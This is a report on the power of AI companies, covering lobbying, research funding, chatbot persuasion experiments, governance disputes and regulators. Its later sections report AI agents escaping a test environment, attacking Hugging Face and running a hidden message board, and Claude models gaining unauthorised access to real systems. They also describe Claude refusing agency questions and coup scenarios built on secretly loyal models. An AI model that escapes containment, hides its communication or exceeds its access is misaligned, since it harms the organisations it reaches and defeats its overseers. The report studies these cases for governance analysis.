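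The Accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Newsom criticised him the next day for failing to introduce binding federal rules. The FTC might still take action against a company that breaks its promise, because it can act against businesses that deceive consumers. It was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

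In December the companies that signed the Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before audits become compulsory in Illinois, and to aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord may therefore lead to audits sooner than any state law. But a company can choose a lenient auditor, or stop taking part, without breaking any law that requires audits.

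### Whether the money bought the law

Leading the Future did not get the national law it wanted, and state laws remain in force, to the disadvantage of its donors. The stalemate in Congress still gives it part of what it sought, because there is no strict federal law and the companies' promises to the White House are voluntary. This could be called a partial success if the group's goal was to avoid all regulation, but it has so far failed to get one set of rules for the whole country.

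Public First can claim less credit for the new state laws than its success in the election might suggest, because all of them passed before November and Illinois legislators from both parties supported SB 315 almost unanimously. None of the three states requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic may have supported the Illinois law partly because they were prepared to do almost everything it required.

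The split between AI donors affected the Bores primary. If one company had employed both Brockman and Amodei, it would have had no reason to fund both sides, and Bores might have faced $8 million in attacks with far less money to answer them. The earlier worked example of a merger had a similar result.

The side that wants stricter rules also gets most of its money from AI. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent $612,000 opposing a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported. Anthropic gave Public First's non-profit arm about 65 times as much. If Anthropic stopped supporting regulation, the campaign for stricter rules would lose its largest known donor. It would still have support from voters, who turned against data centres in dozens of places without funding from an AI company.

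## Influence over research, news and public opinion

AI companies don't control what people think of their industry, as voters' hostility in 2026 shows. But an unpopular company can influence what researchers study, whom journalists quote, and the answers its chatbot gives on other subjects.

### Company money in universities

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies.

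| Professors | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 |
| Those with at least one paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 |

Among professors whose funding sources were known, 52% had received company money. Funding was unknown for another 118, so the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. The share with company funding was 58% both among professors who had written about AI ethics and among AI researchers in general. This gives no sign that companies were singling out ethicists, although the numbers are small.

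A wider count, which included scholarships, past jobs and even internships, found that 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had a financial tie to a technology company. Such internships are common in computer science. The Abdallas expect people who spend years in friendly contact with companies to absorb the companies' outlook, such as the belief that better technology can solve social problems. They don't accuse these researchers of dishonesty or claim that companies meant to influence them. Absorbing an outlook this way would be cultural influence, but it would fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which requires intent.

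None of these counts shows whether funding changed what anyone concluded. There is direct evidence that tobacco executives got an author to change his conclusions. For AI, a fair test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company's grant with those who narrowly missed it. If the two groups had published similar work before the decision and different work afterwards, the grant would be the likely cause. But the companies would have to disclose which applicants narrowly missed out.

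Companies have more direct control over their own staff. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The paper came out anyway and became one of the best-known criticisms of these models.

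Other critics have also found places to publish. The Abdallas' paper and the study of regulatory capture by Birhane and colleagues both appeared at conferences whose major sponsors, according to the latter study, include large technology companies. These examples don't show whether people decided not to write other papers.

### What researchers are able to study

In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Stanford University's AI Index, which counts a broader group of notable models, put industry's share at nearly 90% in 2024.

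Companies could reach this position without corrupting anyone because they pay better than universities, few of which could afford to train a large model. But academics now depend on them. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, argued in 2021 that companies control the tools and software of AI research and so "make the water in which AI research swims", in a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote. Some academics also draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name.

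*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) shows how dependence on AI companies can limit research. The team tested whether larger models are more persuasive. When it gave open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba identical additional training, persuasiveness increased with size. For closed models from OpenAI and xAI, the team had to use outside estimates of their size and didn't know how the companies had trained them. Among models that developers had trained in their own ways, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The researchers couldn't tell whether size had stopped mattering or whether differences in training were hiding its effect.

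Companies may influence the choice of research questions more than the answers. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to people's mental health or ability to think. None dealt with people losing skills because they rely on AI. The leading developers' documents also contained little about these subjects.

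A company has a commercial reason not to ask whether its product is addictive, but academics could have neglected the question for other reasons. Addiction is harder to detect than a violent image, and researchers need to publish, so they often choose problems where they can make quick progress. Chalkidis and Søgaard list industry's influence over academia as one of five possible explanations, and acknowledge that the list relies heavily on their own perception.

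### Who gets quoted in the news

Journalists who write about AI rely heavily on the companies that make it. Birhane and colleagues describe two studies of whom these journalists quote. Tanner and Bryden (2023) examined 1,000 media articles and found that corporate sources were by far the most common. The 25 most-quoted people and organisations included nobody from civil society. Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the New York Times's quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. The newspaper tended to present company insiders as experts and civil society representatives as sceptics.

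*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) looked at 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities, and nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally quote the company, and this gives companies an advantage because they choose when to make announcements.

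News outlets can quote a company without agreeing with it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, which a newspaper under their control would be unlikely to do. To measure influence, researchers would need to record whether journalists accept or challenge companies' claims, and whether readers come to believe those claims. Public hostility to AI suggests that being quoted often hasn't made the industry popular.

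### When a writing assistant has opinions

A company with a popular AI product can reach people without journalists. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They may have accepted its suggestions just to finish sooner. More importantly, they were also more likely to express the assistant's opinion as their own in a survey afterwards. The survey came straight after the writing task, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

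The researchers had deliberately biased the assistant. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, points out that even an apparently neutral assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest. A developer can therefore influence what people write without deciding to promote any opinion.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

In more recent experiments, researchers have explicitly instructed chatbots to change people's minds. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. A *Nature* press release, *Artificial Intelligence: Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), says the chatbot had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed. It moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale after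 about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Science Media Centre Spain warns that a real campaign might get different results, because the participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was much larger. It collected 76,977 responses from UK adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much more people agreed with a statement after talking to the AI, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Several things affected the result:

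- Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instructions were simply to be as persuasive as possible.
- The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most. Using its choices raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.
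- Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
- Giving the model personal information about the user added less than half a point on average.

The results for small models suggest that the largest developers are not the only ones who can build persuasive models, which makes concentration less worrying. But the results also show how much a developer can change a model's persuasiveness without users noticing. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

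*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people. They involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether they were talking to a human. In the first three experiments, the conversations were about British policy issues and typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

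| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After coaching, they made more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

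The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could provide. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

The share of those claims that were false barely correlated with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. A developer therefore can't count on users to catch its model's errors.

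In the fourth experiment, the AI asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave 21 pence more than the control group, while people who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be due to chance. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models, so their results can't be combined to show one rate of decline, but both suggest that one conversation rarely changes someone's mind permanently.

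People who use a chatbot every day might hear the same argument again before its effect wears off. The 2026 study leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen that effect.

### The rules companies write for their models

These experiments show what chatbots can do when told to persuade. Their normal behavior depends on their developers' rules. For example, a company might decide that its model should explain both sides of the abortion debate without giving an opinion. Human raters or another AI system can score the model's answers against that rule, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

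Users see the answer but usually not the rule behind it. They may come to see the model's way of discussing abortion as normal or neutral, much as Lessig expected patients to mistake a doctor's silence for medical judgement. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so one company's choice could become a widely shared norm. This is plausible, but the persuasion experiments don't test it.

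A developer's rules for its model also determine which arguments people can get help with. A developer could let its model write persuasive messages for one campaign but not for its rival. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt political contests in this way even if everyone had the same access to AI.

Some companies publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. Outsiders can check a model's behavior against these documents, though they can't see everything that went into its training.

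In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed the passage allowing this after Reuters asked about it. If the rules had been public, someone would probably have objected much earlier.

The public has had little say in the rules AI companies write for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic used the public's principles to train an experimental model and later added one, about people with disabilities, to Claude's constitution. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and changed some parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with.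 These exercises may have improved the rules, but each company decided which suggestions to accept.

### Exposure and control

An AI company can reach hundreds of millions of people without controlling them. People can put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They have also become warier of AI. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. AI companies became much larger over the same period, which is good evidence that market power doesn't automatically make public opinion of AI favourable.

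Wariness may offer less protection in an actual conversation. Lin and colleagues' participants knew the chatbot would try to influence them, and it still influenced them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

The benefit of having several models depends on whether they move opinion in different directions. Suppose half the public uses one model and half uses another, and each model can move its users' opinions by 2 points. If the models push in opposite directions, average opinion stays the same, although the two groups end up 4 points further apart. If both push in the same direction, average opinion moves by 2 points, just as it would if one company served everyone. Developers could lean the same way without coordinating, particularly on subjects where their interests align, such as who should pay for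 the power lines that data centres need.

Under the republican standard in *Digital Domination*, a company's power over opinion matters even if the company never uses it, as long as it could do so with impunity. The paper applies this standard to advertising and social media algorithms, but it can also be applied to chatbots. In the Grok episodes, users noticed and xAI had to respond, so the company couldn't act with impunity. But users can't object to a bias they don't notice, and people in the persuasion experiments were poor at spotting even false statements. Researchers are better placed to find a hidden bias because they can put the same questions to many models and repeat them after every update, though they can test a closed model only while its developer lets them use it.

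## Who has been able to overrule AI companies

Researchers who find a hidden bias in a chatbot can publish their findings, but they can't make the developer fix it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) think most outsiders are in this position. They define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit it while there is still time, so an evaluator who can only warn has no control. The people with this ability must also be accountable if they fail to use it.

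Since 2023, directors, shareholders, a competitor and several governments have tried to overrule AI companies or their leaders. Some had the legal power to do so but lost, and others found out too late to intervene.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and no vote.

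The directors relied on Altman for much of their information about the company. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures.

The board gave employees little explanation for dismissing Altman, and it soon lost their support. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned five days after he was dismissed, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

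The directors' legal power was therefore not enough to keep Altman out when almost everyone who made the company valuable could leave. But the directors may have been wrong to dismiss him. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan for its non-profit to give up control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because they oversee charities in their states and can go to court to protect a charity's assets. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

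OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general also set conditions for OpenAI. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' gains or losses. The non-profit's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

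OpenAI's restructuring is one of the clearest cases of outsiders changing an AI company's plans. The attorneys general knew about the plan before it took effect, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a court case. However, the non-profit and the company had almost the same board members at the time, so one board was largely supervising itself. The attorneys general had this power only because OpenAI had started as a charity, so they couldn't have used it against a developer that had always been an ordinary business.

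Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, went to court to undo the restructuring. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he also wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. He had filed in 2024, and the time limit was two years for one claim and three for the other. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed all his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

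The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt by Musk, who owns a rival developer, to sabotage a competitor. Musk had a commercial motive, but few people without one could have afforded to bring such a case.

### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Anthropic tried to avoid relying only on its founders' good intentions by creating a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. It described the trust's powers in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

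Control of Anthropic is divided between the trust and the founders. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder who remains at the company has one vote on how to use the special share. If a simple majority is enough, four founders can outvote all other shareholders on these matters.

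The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, Anthropic has given a formal role to its employees, the group that at OpenAI defeated the board by threatening to leave.

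The trust also affects how much protection other shareholders have. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister.

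Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The trust would meet this standard if, for example, it replaced directors to prevent a release that the founders wanted.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was easier to remove because no one outside the company had to agree. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under its policy at the time, the board could approve such changes after consulting the trust, which could object but couldn't veto them.

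Anthropic has nevertheless delayed a model since then. On 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had put off pretraining a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in a six-week delay.

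Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company can make a real sacrifice for safety without a formal pledge. It is weak evidence of an outside check, because Anthropic chose the delay and can decide when to end it. OpenAI has also held back models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies cited their voluntary pauses when they called for stricter rules.

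### Founder control at Meta

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those of older technology companies. At Meta, one founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has control, and there is no legal trust. He had more than 60% of the votes in October 2025 (Renta, 2025, *Who Will Control AI?*), so the other shareholders can't remove him or change the company's AI policy, even if they all agree.

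Shareholders have occasionally stopped Mark Zuckerberg by suing. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares, which would have let him sell much of his stake and keep control. Shareholders sued, and he abandoned the plan in 2017, days before he was due to testify.

Such lawsuits have become harder to win. Renta, who works for a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, describes how Delaware changed its company law in 2025 after Musk and Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies to other states. The change makes it harder to challenge deals in which a company's leaders have a personal interest. Texas, where Musk moved Tesla and SpaceX, now lets companies block many lawsuits by shareholders without a very large stake.

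If the threats caused Delaware to act, two powerful men helped weaken a law that constrained them. Delaware also had a financial reason to keep companies, since it earns a large part of its revenue from registering them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

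Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a United Nations scientific panel's account of an earlier warning that OpenAI missed. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but didn't understand how serious it was until an audit in July. The agents had been communicating through a message board that OpenAI didn't know about. After OpenAI wiped the board and restarted the tests, the agents built another within days.

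OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but didn't know it needed to. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but could only protect its own systems. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published reviews of the incident in August but had no authority over what OpenAI did next.

OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor, Anthropic, to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outsider would have struggled to find these. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding at least one.

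Governments also sometimes depend on companies to tell them about incidents, and they can't respond to one they haven't heard about, however much legal power they have. Australia, for example, received delayed notice of an incident involving the online portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently giving outside evaluators the same level of access as its employees. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the general direction but said the details needed work.

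Embedded evaluators would probably be more likely to notice something like the message board, because they could read internal records and question engineers while a test was running. But the pledges don't give them the power to stop anything. The companies also made these commitments voluntarily, like their promises about auditors in the White House Accord. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that evaluators who work inside a company can still be independent, as long as the company doesn't pay them and they don't answer to it.

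Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, accepts that embedded evaluators might be a good idea but, like the R Street Institute, fears that compulsory safety measures would protect large companies from smaller rivals. He also finds it suspicious that fierce competitors agreed so quickly. The companies may have been sincere, since their models had just caused serious incidents. Most of his objection could also be resolved by a law that covers only the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would.

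Amodei's proposals of 30 November would go further than the pledges. He asked Congress to require embedded evaluators and to let the government temporarily halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next one. So far these are only the requests of one company's chief executive, but if Congress adopted them, someone outside the companies would have both information and the power to act on it.

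### Investigations by governments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI companies without being invited to, and it is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others have harmed consumers through unfair or deceptive practices. The agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

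In October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. It asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. On 26 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC had since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on the same day that the company was presenting itself to investors.

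The FTC can obtain information that a company would prefer to keep private, but it hasn't yet shown how it will use that information. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violations. Consumer protection law is also not well suited to overruling AI companies, because it doesn't require approval before training or releasing a dangerous model.

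The FTC's independence is another concern. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has largely followed President Trump's priorities and sits on a White House task force that aims to strengthen the US AI industry. Trump has said he would "only encourage AI", but also that law enforcement agencies would "rein things in if we have to". The investigation is some evidence that he also meant the second statement.

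Other authorities don't depend on the president's support. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information the same month, and may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Greek report based on Bloomberg's sources. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, so the companies could argue that it doesn't cover internal tests, but the Commission could reply that they failed to assess the risks of those tests properly.

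The US Congress will also be better able to investigate AI companies after Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members of Congress plan to examine. In November, for example, 37 House Democrats objected to Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for their students. In the minority, they could only write to Google and the regulators, but from January the committees their party controls will be able to issue subpoenas.

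### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has used its power most forcefully against a company that wanted to restrict military use of its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

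When negotiations failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. This allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and to bar its contractors from using it in their work for the military. Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first law, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about how the military should use AI. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

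On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one against Anthropic on the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system, while the second covers the same risk from "any person". The majority therefore decided that the government didn't need to show that Anthropic had hostile intentions. It also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

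The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger Claude posed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery.

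Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

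The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and stop being its customer without the company's agreement, but it didn't get Anthropic to accept its terms.

### Information, power and consent

| Who tried to overrule whom | What they knew | What they could do | Did they need the company's consent? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, Altman | Less than he did | Dismiss him | Not legally, but they needed employees to stay | Altman is still chief executive |
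| Two attorneys general, OpenAI | The plan, before it took effect | Go to court to block it | No | The non-profit keeps control, with conditions |
| Musk, OpenAI | Its early history, as a founder | Ask a court to undo the restructuring | No | He lost because he sued too late |
| Shareholders, Zuckerberg | What Meta disclosed or a court made it reveal | Sue, but not outvote him | His, to change company policy by vote | He keeps majority control |
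| Embedded evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI | As much as employees, if the companies keep their pledges | Warn | Yes | The pledges are voluntary |
| FTC, AI companies | Whatever its subpoenas reveal | Take companies to court | No | It has demanded documents and testimony |
| Pentagon, Anthropic | Its terms and some of Claude's refusals | Exclude it from military contracts | No | The courts upheld one designation and struck down the other |

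Of these groups, the attorneys general had the best combination of early information and legal power, and they secured lasting changes. OpenAI's directors had the power to act but not enough support. The evaluators may soon have excellent information, but companies can ignore their advice.

It is hard to know how often the threat of intervention is enough to change a company's plans. OpenAI gave up its original restructuring plan before any court ordered it to, and other companies may have dropped plans the public never heard about. But outsiders also can't challenge a harmful decision they don't know about, so a list of known disputes leaves out some of the worst failures too.

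### Governments as regulators and customers

One reply to fears about powerful AI companies is that governments remain much stronger. A government can fine a company, ban its products or prosecute its executives, and no AI company has a police force or an army to resist with. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the Pentagon excluded one of the world's most valuable companies from its supply chain. In Bengal, no government could restrain the East India Company in this way, because the company was the government.

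However, governments also buy AI, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments may depend on the companies they regulate for operations, investments and taxes. A regulator may hesitate to punish a company if the army or the tax office can't work without it.

This didn't protect Anthropic. In April 2026 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It said a suspension would make the government keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government was willing to stop buying services from Anthropic that the court considered critical.

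A more serious problem is that what a government wants as a customer may differ from what the public needs from it as a regulator. The Pentagon used its power to seek fewer restrictions on AI, including on its use to surveil Americans. People worried about such surveillance would have had more reason to side with the company, and they had to rely on the courts to restrain the government.

The government's power as a customer also depends on having another supplier. The Pentagon could buy AI models from Anthropic's competitors, but officials felt unable to cancel most of SpaceX's contracts during Musk's quarrel with Trump.

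## Whether one dominant developer would be more dangerous than several rivals

No AI developer has yet been far enough ahead to ignore its rivals, so the evidence on what would happen if one pulled away consists of arguments and simple models. We can test some of their premises, though, because researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Power that doesn't depend on people

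Powerful people have always needed other people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run its business. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought gives these examples in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. She argues that the leaders of large undertakings have to convince their workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 but had to take him back because employees threatened to leave. A company whose AI systems did most of the work would have much less to fear from such a threat.

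Officials and soldiers are also a check, because they can refuse an unlawful order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him personally. A developer could secretly train its models to serve one person, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later models they help build. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or persuade before anyone outside knew what the systems could do.

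A developer without close rivals would find it easier to give its models secret loyalties and to keep exclusive access to their capabilities. Outsiders with much weaker models might not find a secret loyalty, but a rival with an equally capable model would have a better chance and a commercial reason to announce it.

A coup of this kind would still need a lot to go wrong. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and armed forces have good reason to test AI systems carefully before relying on them. But a few battalions have sometimes seized power when other forces didn't intervene, so an army could be vulnerable without automating everything.

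Power could also become concentrated without force. Governments have a financial reason to look after their people, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. Hadshar worries that this reason would disappear if most tax came from AI companies. 80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with a story about an invented company, Apex AI, in which a council of officials and company executives controls US AI development by 2032. The president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the country's computing power for AI. The council's AI systems, which run on Apex's technology, forecast economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the president's proposal is dropped. Apex has legal, market and cultural influence at once. The story is fictional, so it can't show how likely any of this is.

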